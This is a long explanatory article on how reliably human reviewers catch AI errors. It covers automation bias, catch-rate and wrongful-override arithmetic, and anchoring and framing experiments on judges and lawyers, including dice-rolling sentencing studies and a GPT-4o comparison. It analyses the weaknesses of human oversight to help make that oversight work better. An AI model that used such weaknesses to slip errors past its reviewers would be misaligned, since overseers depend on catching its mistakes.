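# How reliably experts catch confident AI errors, and what experiments on judges show

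## What a human check on AI is supposed to do, and how its failure is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person reviews an AI system's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. That person may be a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked up, or a judge who sees a computer's risk score before deciding on bail. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for such oversight in high-risk settings, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024).

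Human oversight of AI assumes that a qualified reviewer who sees a wrong output will usually notice it and stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, discusses a stronger version, that operators will inevitably detect anomalies, under the heading of flawed assumptions in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The basic assumption has some support. Reviewers have training that the system's buyers trust, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases where human operators did find a machine's mistakes. But the same paper finds it ironic that organisations often adopt an AI system because they hope it will decide better than their experts, and then appoint those experts to oversee it. Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, made a similar complaint about industrial automation in 1983 and called the human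 monitor's task impossible.

Whether it is impossible, or merely hard, depends on how often reviewers catch errors, and counting that takes some care.

### Bias that only a comparison can reveal

Expert judgment is hard to grade. If a judge sentences a thief to eight months, nobody can prove that six was the right number. Psychologists instead test whether irrelevant details change people's judgments. They write two versions of a short, usually invented case (a vignette) that differ only in a detail that should not matter, then randomly assign participants to one version or the other. Random assignment spreads differences in strictness and care about evenly across the two groups, so if the group averages differ by more than chance would produce, the irrelevant detail caused the difference. Experimenters can then measure how far the detail shifted the group's average, but they cannot tell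 whether any one participant's answer was biased.

The best-known effect of this sort is anchoring, in which a number or answer that a person sees before making a judgment (the anchor) pulls the judgment toward it. This happens even when everyone knows that the anchor carries no information. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent, while those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45 percent. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people starting from the number and adjusting too little.

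A framing effect is a change in decision that comes from describing the same facts or outcomes in different words. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the classic demonstration. It asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600, and to choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. Another 155 people read that 400 would die for certain under one programme, while the other gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent of them took the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die. Either choice is defensible, but the wording should not decide it, and only a comparison of the two groups shows that it did. Most of the published figures came from students, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in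 university faculty and physicians, so expertise did not clearly prevent the effect.

### Mistakes people make with a machine's help

When people are shown an AI system's answer instead of an irrelevant number, the relevant term is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking and to discount evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output (a nurse gives ten times the right dose because the dosing software recommended it), and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm (a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked). A reviewer who checks only what the software flags could eliminate every error of commission without preventing any errors of omission.

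Reviewers miss some errors because they are saving effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were shown AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they held favourable attitudes towards AI. Trust therefore matters too, but reviewers can let errors through even when they don't trust the AI.

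Over-reliance is a narrower idea: accepting a wrong AI output in a case the person would have judged correctly alone. A dermatologist who would rightly have called a mole harmless, and who calls it cancer after reading the AI's answer, has over-relied. Appropriate reliance runs the other way. It means accepting a correct output in a case the person would have got wrong alone, as when the dermatologist would have missed a melanoma and the software's warning puts that right. Both definitions require knowing what the person would have said without help. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, therefore took a first answer from each participant, showed the AI's advice, and took a second answer. They sorted the results by a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

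| First answer | AI advice | Second answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to the AI's | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to the AI's | Appropriate reliance ("correct AI reliance" in the original) |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

If a person's first answer already matches the AI's, the case can't be used to measure reliance, because nobody can tell agreement from obedience. Researchers use the terms more loosely than the table suggests. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts definitions in which over-reliance is any acceptance of wrong advice, and appropriate reliance is both telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. Two studies may therefore use the same term for figures that measure different things.

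In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25 percent threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 560 assisted judgments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

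The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, or 38 out of 560. The 560 judgments include those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where over-reliance was possible. But no group did the second round without AI, so some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency between two looks at the same slide. The experts' estimates also got closer to the truth on average with the AI's help, although the threshold count was slightly worse with it.

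### The arithmetic of review

Simpler measures are useful for deciding whether to deploy a system. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer identifies and rejects or corrects. A clerk who spots six of ten invented citations has a catch rate of 60 percent. Unlike over-reliance, the catch rate counts every wrong output, including those the reviewer would have got wrong without the AI, so a low rate can come from either ignorance or deference. Wrongful override means rejecting a correct output, as when a doctor replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

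Call the AI's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *w*. Suppose that a reviewer who catches an error always puts the right answer in its place, and that every wrongful override creates a new error. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones but wrongly overrides 2 percent of the correct ones. The reviewer catches 30 errors, misses 20, and introduces 19 new ones by overriding some of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 39 errors, compared with 50 without a reviewer, so catching 60 percent of the errors reduces the total by only about a fifth.

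Review reduces the total number of errors only while *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. In this example, the wrongful override rate has to stay below about 3.2 percent. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If a better system made 10 errors in 1,000 and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, the reviewer would miss 4 of them and add about 20 new ones, raising the total from 10 to about 24. Real reviewers would probably override less often once they learned how good the system was, though they might also check less.

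The assumed catch rate of 60 percent looks high beside one recent measurement. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 percent of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7 percent when it came with one, a difference well within chance. With a catch rate of 40 percent, the example would end with 49 errors, only one fewer than without the review.

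The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A hospital might gladly accept 19 unnecessary follow-up tests to find 30 tumours. It should then weight the two terms by how much harm each kind of error does, and the reviewer may be well worth having even when the raw count of errors goes up.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can fail to improve results. Langer and colleagues explain why using signal detection theory, a framework for describing how people pick out a faint signal from noise. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. Suspicion changes only response bias, so catches and wrongful overrides rise together. In the simplest textbook version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width,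 raising the catch rate of the reviewer in the example from 60 to 80 percent would also raise wrongful overrides from 2 to about 7 percent. The result would be about 78 errors, compared with 50 if nobody checked.

Raising *c* without also raising *w* requires better sensitivity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several obstacles to this, including badly designed interfaces, too little time with the material, and gaps in attention, motivation and training. A catch rate published without a wrongful override rate is hard to interpret, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100 percent of errors.

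### When following the machine is reasonable

The analogy between a wheel of fortune and an AI system is limited because an answer from a system that is usually right carries information. A sensible person should move somewhat towards that answer, whereas any movement towards the wheel's number is a mistake, since the number is unrelated to the United Nations.

Researchers often measure the movement as the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

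(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight near 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, while people on average move only about 0.3 of the way. Their pathologists scored 0.51 on a closely related scale. The AI's number did shift their answers, which the researchers call a moderate anchoring effect, but the average alone cannot show whether the pathologists were biased or making good use of a second opinion. The same limitation applies to the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people drop their own answer for the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists among the common measures.

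In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticize the usual definition of good reliance, "accept the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong", because it grades people on something they could not know when they decided. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them, but the reviewer cannot tell from the files which 80. The best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time, which results in 20 errors. A reviewer who accepts 80 answers at random and rejects 20, to match the odds, should expect 32 errors. Yet under the usual definition, the better policy counts as 20 cases of over-reliance and a catch rate of zero.

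Their alternative compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the files in the example did contain enough information to tell good answers from bad, the reviewer who accepts 80 at random would follow the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, and all 32 errors would be discrimination loss. The two losses can call for different remedies. Reviewers who misjudge the AI's general accuracy may only need to be told the figure, whereas reviewers who fail to use the information they have may need better displays, better incentives or a procedure that makes them think before they accept.

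A human check on AI fails when the reviewer's judgment shifts as far towards the AI's wrong answers as towards its right ones. The reviewer may be behaving reasonably if the file offers no way to tell the two apart, but the check is still worthless because it lets errors through at the same rate as correct answers.

The pathologists did better than that. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own first answer, and 0.30 when it was further away. So the experts could tell to a fair extent when to rely on the AI, though bad advice still moved them. The real gap is probably somewhat narrower, because a second look at a slide tends to give an estimate near the truth, and so near the AI's number when the AI was accurate. That would produce some difference even among experts who ignored the AI.

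## Federal judges shown irrelevant numbers and reworded choices

Experiments on judges use numbers and wordings that ought to move nobody, so they avoid the question of how far a reviewer ought to move towards an AI's estimate. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 United States magistrate judges, who handle much of the pre-trial work in the federal trial courts and decide some civil cases outright. The researchers describe these judges as experienced, well trained and highly motivated, but they found all five of the well-known errors of judgment they looked for. Wistrich was a magistrate judge himself, so the researchers were hardly hostile to the profession.

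In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) describe how their team has recruited judges at conferences for many projects. One or two of the researchers give a talk at a judicial training event under a vague title such as "judicial decisionmaking". Before the talk, they ask the audience to complete a written questionnaire containing three to five hypothetical cases. Each judge answers anonymously and reads one randomly chosen version of each case. Most of the talks are plenary sessions, so the audience is not limited to judges interested in psychology, and only about one percent ask the researchers to leave their answers out. The samples therefore probably represent judges who attend such events fairly well, although the cases are short and invented.

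### A motion that the judges rejected

To test anchoring, the team wrote a personal injury case. A truck that a delivery company had failed to maintain lost its brakes at a traffic light and hit a self-employed electrician, who spent months in hospital and lost the use of his legs. The judges had only to decide his compensation. One group named a sum without any other task. The other group first ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case for falling short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal lawsuit of that type. The request had no merit, since the man had obviously lost far more than that, and all but two of the judges who ruled on it turned it down.

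*Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) reports that the 66 judges who never saw the request awarded an average of $1,249,000, while the 50 who saw it awarded an average of $882,000, or 29 percent less. The 25th percentile was also lower among judges who saw the request ($288,000, compared with $500,000), so a few unusual awards do not explain the gap.

So the judges rejected the argument as bad but still gave the plaintiff about $367,000 less. The arithmetic of review was based on the assumption that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. If reviewers who reject an AI's figure behave like these judges, their own figure may still be too close to the AI's.

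The team found a bigger effect in a later experiment about a schoolteacher who lost his right arm in a road accident. Some judges learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million during failed settlement talks, while others learned only that he wanted a lot of money. The average award was $2,210,000 among the 38 judges who saw the figure and $808,000 among the 37 who did not. A few very large awards can inflate an average, and the medians were closer together, at $1 million and $700,000. Judges might also take a lawyer's demand as a hint about how serious the injuries are, although the rules of evidence forbid them to use it.

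Nobody could say that about a street address. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a post on a law blog in which the researchers summarise their work, describes a case about a bar that broke a noise ordinance by putting a band outside late at night. They asked 526 judges from seven jurisdictions to set a fine. Half of them read that the bar was named Roadhouse 58, after its street number, and the other half that it was named Roadhouse 11,866. The median fine was $1,000 for the first and $1,683 for the second, a difference that chance would produce only about four times in a hundred. Seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866. Perhaps some of them misread the page, but seven people out of roughly 260 cannot move a median very far. (Researchers in Germany made the same point by having lawyers roll dice.)

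Anchors can also come from the way a court organises its work. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages, although legislatures pass caps to keep awards down. A plaintiff's remark about an award on a court television show also affected their decisions. Judges gave a more serious offender far less prison time when they had just sentenced a minor offender to several months than when they sentenced the more serious offender first. Designers of software that queues cases or displays recommended sentences also have to choose an order or a unit, and they may not realise that the choice matters.

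Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people adjust too little from the anchor. Others think that asking whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that support it, so a judge who considers $10 million thinks of the worst aspects of losing an arm. A third theory is that the anchor changes how big other numbers look, so $1 million seems modest after $10 million. Rachlinski and colleagues think courts are especially susceptible because judges have no dollar value in mind for a lost arm and construct one on the spot from whatever information is at hand.

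The researchers know of only one sure way to avoid anchoring, which is never to see the anchor. Showing people a second number to pull them in the other direction does not work, since they tend to fix on one of the two. A reviewer has to see the AI's output eventually, so the nearest equivalent would be to write down their own answer first.

### The same case as a gain and as a loss

For framing, the 2001 questionnaire used a copyright dispute on the eve of trial. The plaintiff was claiming $200,000 and had a 50 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $50,000 in lawyers' fees. Half of the judges advised the plaintiff, who had an offer of $60,000 from the defendant. On average, going to trial would bring the plaintiff

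0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000

so the offer was better by $10,000. The other half advised the defendant, who could settle by paying $140,000. A trial would cost the defendant, on average,

0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000

so settling was again better by $10,000. A judge who went by the arithmetic would give both sides the same advice. In fact the judges recommended settlement more often to the plaintiff, who would pocket a certain gain, than to the defendant, who would take a certain loss. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that the difference was smaller than among other people who had considered similar problems.

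In a later test, the same researchers asked 38 administrative law judges in New York City about a landlord's payment system. 47 percent called the system unfair when it added $50 to the rent for paying by credit card, compared with 5 percent when it took $50 off for paying in cash.

Neither of those tests asked a judge to decide a legal claim. Rachlinski and Wistrich therefore wrote a series of legal disputes, each in two versions, and gave them to a total of 1,186 judges. In one version somebody suffers a loss, and in the other somebody misses out on a gain of similar value. Six of the results from Rachlinski and Wistrich were:

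| Dispute, and what the judges decided | Judges answering | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant's pay falls 7 percent in real terms: share calling it unfair | 40 | 45% (pay cut, no inflation) | 0% (5% rise, 12% inflation) |
| Two collectors mistake which video game they are trading: share cancelling the sale | 49 | 82% (buyer paid $38,000 for a $1 game) | 41% (seller took $1 for a $38,000 game) |
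| A 61-year-old alleges age discrimination: share finding for him | 143 | 30% (fired) | 14% (not hired) |
| A hospital's negligence leaves a man blind: median award | 190 | $2.5 million (he lost his sight) | $1.5 million (he failed to regain it) |
| An agency cancels a developer's water rights: share upholding the agency | 202 | 76% (he owned the rights) | 87% (he had an option to buy them) |
| A drug company picks the vaccine with the certain result: share calling the choice appropriate | 201 | 74% ("400 people would die") | 91% ("200 people would be saved") |

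The two cases are more alike in some of these pairs than in others. A seller who puts a $1 game among his most expensive stock might look like a cheat, even though the text makes clear that both collectors were mistaken. Someone who has just gone blind has more adapting to do than someone who was already blind. Rachlinski and Wistrich concede most of this, so a judge could have sensible reasons for treating the two cases in some pairs differently.

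The vaccine case is harder to dismiss because it changes only the wording, and it closely copies Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. When the text described the outcomes as deaths, the share of judges favouring the certain option fell by 17 percentage points, about a third of the drop in the original experiment. The tasks were different, though, so this comparison doesn't show that legal training removes two thirds of the effect. The judges were assessing a company's past decision, and most were content to leave it alone under either wording.

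A reviewer normally sees only one version of a case. If a language model writes the summary, its wording determines whether the reviewer reads about the 200 or the 400, even if everything in the summary is true. Rachlinski and Wistrich advise judges to "imagine the opposite", that is, to ask whether they would decide differently if the person with something at stake were in the reverse position. They suspect that framing will still influence outcomes.

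### Hindsight, statistics and self-assessment

Guthrie and colleagues found judges somewhat less prone than lay people to two errors, framing and the inverse fallacy. The inverse fallacy is confusing the chance of seeing some evidence if a claim is true with the chance that the claim is true given the evidence. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of forged signatures and 1 percent of genuine ones, and one signature in 1,000 is forged. Out of 100,000 signatures, it will flag 90 forgeries and 999 genuine ones, so a flagged signature has about an 8 percent chance of being forged. Someone who says 90 percent has committed the fallacy. To test for hindsight bias, the team described a prisoner's lawsuit to three groups of judges, told each group a different result on appeal, and asked which result had been most likely beforehand. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the lower court, 81.5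 percent said they would have predicted it, compared with 27.8 percent of those told that it had thrown out the penalty. The team also asked 155 judges how often higher courts had reversed them compared with the other judges in the room, and 87.7 percent put themselves in the half reversed less often.

Later evidence of hindsight bias in judges is mixed. Guthrie cites work by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who found little sign of the bias among judges at a law and economics conference. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 article by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who found the bias when judges assessed negligence. The self-assessment result needs no control group, because 87.7 percent of the judges placed themselves in the better half of their group, and they cannot all be right. This is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own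 reports of how carefully they check.

### Evidence that judges exclude and remember

Judges are expected to be good at disregarding information they shouldn't use. Courts keep a lot of evidence from juries, but a judge sitting without a jury may have to look at a document, rule it inadmissible, and then decide the case as though it did not exist. A reviewer who has read a wrong AI answer is in much the same position.

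Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos tested whether judges in Ohio could ignore excluded evidence in 1992, using a case about a man who said that a petrol can had exploded in his hands. None of the judges who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable. Other judges also read that the company had later sent customers a warning and recall letter, and that an earlier judge had excluded the letter from the trial. Of these, 25 percent held the company liable. Among jurors, the share rose from about 9 to 27 percent, which suggests that the judges' training did not protect them from being influenced by the letter.

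Guthrie reports similar experiments that he ran with Wistrich and Rachlinski. In one, a consultant named Jones claimed that a film studio had promised him over breakfast to credit him as a producer. Without further evidence, 25 of 45 judges found for him. Another group ruled on whether the studio could use a tape on which Jones admitted to his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. The law protects such conversations, and 24 of the 36 judges in this group kept the tape out. Only 7 of those 24 (29 percent) then found for Jones, compared with 56 percent of the first group.

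That comparison is slightly unfair because it drops the 12 judges who allowed the tape, so the 24 who remain are no longer a random selection. But those 24 sided with Jones about the tape, so they were probably, if anything, more sympathetic to him than average. If so, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

The evidence was weaker in a case about an injured mechanic with an old fraud conviction. More than 80 percent of the judges who heard of the conviction ruled it inadmissible. Those who did so awarded him an average of $685,000 for pain and suffering, compared with $778,000 from judges who did not know about it, but the difference was only marginally significant. Judges also failed to disregard an alleged rape victim's sexual history and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing.

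Vidmar (2011), a Duke University psychologist who had no part in the experiments, notes in the review *The Psychology of Trial Judging* that the judges did manage to set aside the results of an improper search and an inadmissible confession. Both would normally be damning. A secret that sinks a contract claim is surely no harder to forget than a confession to a crime, so the strength of the evidence does not explain why the judges could set aside the confession but not the secret.

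### What a definite rule can do

One possible explanation is that the law on searches and confessions is detailed and takes the judge through a series of narrower questions, such as whether there was a warrant and, if not, whether the police had good enough grounds without one. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) argue that judges mostly decide by intuition and sometimes override it by deliberate reasoning. A rule made up of steps gives judges an occasion to deliberate. They also recommend checklists, scripts and written opinions for this purpose.

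Rules can also work more crudely, by limiting how far a judge can err. If a guideline requires a sentence of between 24 and 30 months, no anchor can shift the sentence by more than six months. Real sentences provide some evidence for this. Vidmar describes David Mustard's analysis of 77,235 offenders sentenced under the federal guidelines, which found disparities by race, ethnicity and gender after controlling for many features of the cases. The disparities arose mainly where judges departed from the guidelines, and much less from their choices within the prescribed ranges. Differences that Mustard could not measure, such as the quality of the defence lawyers, may account for some of the disparity.

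But the rule about old convictions is also definite. It generally excludes a conviction once ten years have passed since the end of the sentence, and most of the judges applied it correctly. The rule covers only whether the evidence is admitted, and the judges' answers seem to have shifted on a different question, how much an injured arm is worth. A rule may therefore protect judges' answers only on the question it settles.

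The breach of contract case in the 2018 experiments fits this reading. Judges read about a flooring contractor who abandoned a job either to avoid losing $1,000 or to earn $1,000 more elsewhere. Contract law bases damages on the customer's loss, so the contractor's motive was legally irrelevant. Judges awarded an average of $10,400 when he wanted more profit and $8,000 when he was avoiding a loss. The difference was marginally significant, and many judges chose one of a few round figures. Lay people had reacted more strongly in an earlier version, but they answered a somewhat different question.

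This explanation is incomplete, because a judge who has excluded a confession must still weigh the remaining evidence without a rule for doing so. Judges may get a lot of practice at this in criminal courts, or they may be wary of a conviction that an appeal court could easily overturn. Vidmar stresses that the prospect of reversal constrains judges. The experiments do not separate these possibilities. If definite rules helped the judges, a reviewer of AI output should do better with specific things to verify than with a general instruction to decide whether the answer seems right.

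### Sympathy, precedent and GPT-4o

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) concluded in *Heart Versus Head* that judges' feelings about the parties can also affect decisions when the law is unclear, the facts are in dispute or the judge has wide discretion.

Another experiment gave 31 US federal judges one of four versions of a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Each version portrayed the defendant as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, while precedent did not appear to influence them as much. Law students in the same experiment showed the reverse pattern. This conflicts with the expectation that experience on the bench makes people more faithful to the law, but each comparison was between groups of only about 15 and 16 judges, so the experiment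 could easily have missed a moderate influence.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which matched the students' results and was the opposite of the judges'. They tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They describe it as a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and disregards everything else.

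Someone who thinks mercy has a place in an appeal may prefer the judges' decisions, while someone who wants like cases to end alike will prefer GPT-4o's. The latter has reason to worry about a judge who reviews the model's draft and overrides a correct reading of precedent because the defendant seems likeable. But the difference between the judges and the model could also be useful, since a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the model will catch few of them. Both interpretations rest on one invented case and a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

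## German lawyers who rolled dice before sentencing, and how well the result holds up

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, three psychologists in Germany, reports four related experiments. In one, lawyers rolled dice themselves before sentencing, so they could neither overlook the number nor take it seriously. The judges who fined Roadhouse 11,866, by contrast, may not have noticed the street number. Retellings often get the details wrong, and the experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests, although other work supports the main point.

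### From a journalist's phone call to loaded dice

In each experiment, participants read a criminal case file and the relevant law, encountered a number, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. The files, which the team compiled with legal experts, included witness statements and expert opinions. Participants judged them realistic and complete, according to Englich's review of the research, *Blind or Biased?* (2006).

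The team first tested a number suggested by a journalist, who has no role in sentencing. Participants read about a rape case and then imagined the journalist phoning to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year or, for other participants, three years.

A journalist might know roughly what sentences courts give for rape, so the next experiment ruled out any such knowledge. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation. Participants read that this number had been chosen at random and reflected no legal expertise.

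Some participants may not have believed the instructions, so in the dice experiment, junior lawyers with a little experience of criminal courts rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand for the same shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Each lawyer wrote the result on the questionnaire, said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence.

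The group sizes and effect sizes below come from Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues' *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), a statistical summary of the field. The percentage for the journalist experiment comes from The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*. The approximate averages for the other two experiments come from charts in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* One chart gives the dice results in years, but no sentence in that experiment exceeded twelve months.

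| Source of the number | Participants | Low and high anchor | Average sentences | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 42 legal professionals | 1 year, 3 years | 32% longer after the high anchor | 0.83 |
| Demand described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 months, 9 months | about 4 and 6 months | 0.71 |
| Dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 months, 9 months | about 5 and 8 months | 0.80 |

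The effect size *d* is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. When *d* is 0.8, the average person in the high-anchor group gives a longer sentence than about 79 percent of the low-anchor group.

The two dice results differed by six months and the average sentences by about three, so the sentences shifted by roughly half the difference between the rolls. The pathologists who saw an AI's estimate of tumour cells gave it a similar weight, though the two measures are not identical. Unlike the dice rolls, the AI's estimate was evidence about the case being judged.

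After passing sentence, 79 percent of the junior lawyers said the number on the dice had not been relevant to their decision. The other 21 percent said it had been, which seems high. Englich suggests that some of them had noticed the number's influence on their sentence.

The fourth experiment tested why anchors work. Legal experts again rolled dice and compared the result with the sentence they thought right. Before choosing a sentence, they sorted words on a computer screen as fast as they could, by whether each word counted against the shoplifter or in her favour. They sorted the incriminating words much faster after a high roll than after a low one.

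Popular accounts have exaggerated the experiment. *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases*, an article from the law firm Carlton Fields, repeats a version in which judges with an average of more than 15 years on the bench rolled dice before deciding on a prison term. The participants were in fact junior lawyers, and the sentences were on probation. The 15 years may have come from an earlier experiment by Englich and Mussweiler with only 16 participants, who had that much experience on average. Englich may have added to the confusion by using "judges" for anyone who plays the judge in an experiment.

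### Experience made the lawyers surer of themselves

Experienced lawyers took part in the experiment with the random demand, and they too gave longer sentences after the higher number. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* reports that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. Another experiment by the team compared people with and without experience of criminal cases. The only reliable difference Englich found was that the experienced participants felt much more certain of their sentences. Their certainty did not correlate with how far the anchor had moved them.

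That comparison involved 42 people. Dividing them by experience and anchor leaves about ten in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The result is therefore consistent with experience making no difference to susceptibility or moderately reducing it.

Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, used the shoplifting case again with larger groups. Of their 163 participants, 78 were junior lawyers and 85 were students of other subjects. They first wrote for about ten minutes about a happy or a sad event in their lives, because the researchers expected mood to change how thoroughly people think. Then they read the prosecutor's demand for three or nine months, followed by a defence demand that was always one month. These average sentences, in months, are from Englich and Soder:

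| Participants and mood | After a demand for 3 months | After a demand for 9 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, sad | 4.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Junior lawyers, happy | 5.4 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Students, sad | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Students, happy | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

The prosecutor's demand influenced the lawyers whatever their mood, but hardly influenced the happy students. This interaction between training, mood and the demand only just reached statistical significance, so it does not show that legal training makes people easier to anchor. Nobody told the participants that the demand was random, so they also had some reason to consider it. But the lawyers again felt more certain than the students, averaging 6.4 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.8.

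Asking reviewers how sure they are, and rechecking only the cases they are unsure about, would not have identified the lawyers whom the anchor had moved most.

### How a number can change the evidence

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust too little from the anchor, which psychologists call insufficient adjustment. Later researchers suggested that people stop adjusting when they reach the nearest edge of the range they find acceptable. A lawyer who considers anything from four to eight months defensible would come down from nine and stop at eight, or go up from three and stop at four.

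Englich thinks adjustment explains only some cases. A person has no reason to adjust away from a number that is already acceptable, and nine months was acceptable to many participants, some of whom gave as many as twelve. Experiments by other researchers found that adjustment contributes mainly when people come up with an obviously wrong starting value themselves.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a rival theory, selective accessibility, in which considering an anchor brings supporting facts to mind. People tend to test an idea by looking for facts that fit it, so a lawyer who has to say whether nine months is too high or too low may think of the eleven earlier thefts and the failure of milder penalties. Those facts are then easier to recall when the lawyer chooses a sentence. A lawyer who first considers three months may think instead of how little the stolen goods were worth.

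On this account, a reviewer can dismiss the number and still be influenced by it, because the facts it brought to mind are true and relevant. The lawyer who rolled a nine would see the case as worse, even without believing that the dice meant anything.

The word-sorting result supports this account, under which a high roll should make incriminating facts easier to retrieve. Mussweiler and Strack had found a similar effect with cars. People asked whether the average new car cost more or less than 40,000 marks were quicker to recognise names like Mercedes and BMW than people asked about 20,000 marks. Neither experiment proves that the easily retrieved facts caused the later judgment. The dice might have affected the sorting and the sentence separately.

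Some related evidence has held up badly. Englich's review cites an experiment in which anchors worked even when flashed on a screen too briefly for people to see. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Röseler and colleagues tried to repeat the finding in 2021 and failed. Their tests had many participants and followed plans published in advance. The lawyers could see their dice, so the failure does not undermine the dice experiment, but it weakens the claim that anchors work without people noticing them.

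Scale distortion is the theory that an anchor only changes how big other numbers look. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the available evidence favours neither this theory nor selective accessibility, and that each may explain part of the effect.

### Whether arguing against the anchor helps

The theories suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, then a warning, a reward for accuracy or a good argument against the anchor should make them adjust further. If selective accessibility is the cause, effort can backfire, because a conscientious person who examines the number closely may find more facts that support it. They have to look for facts against it instead. Mussweiler, Strack and a colleague reported in 2000 that car experts were less affected by a suggested price after thinking of reasons why it might be wrong.

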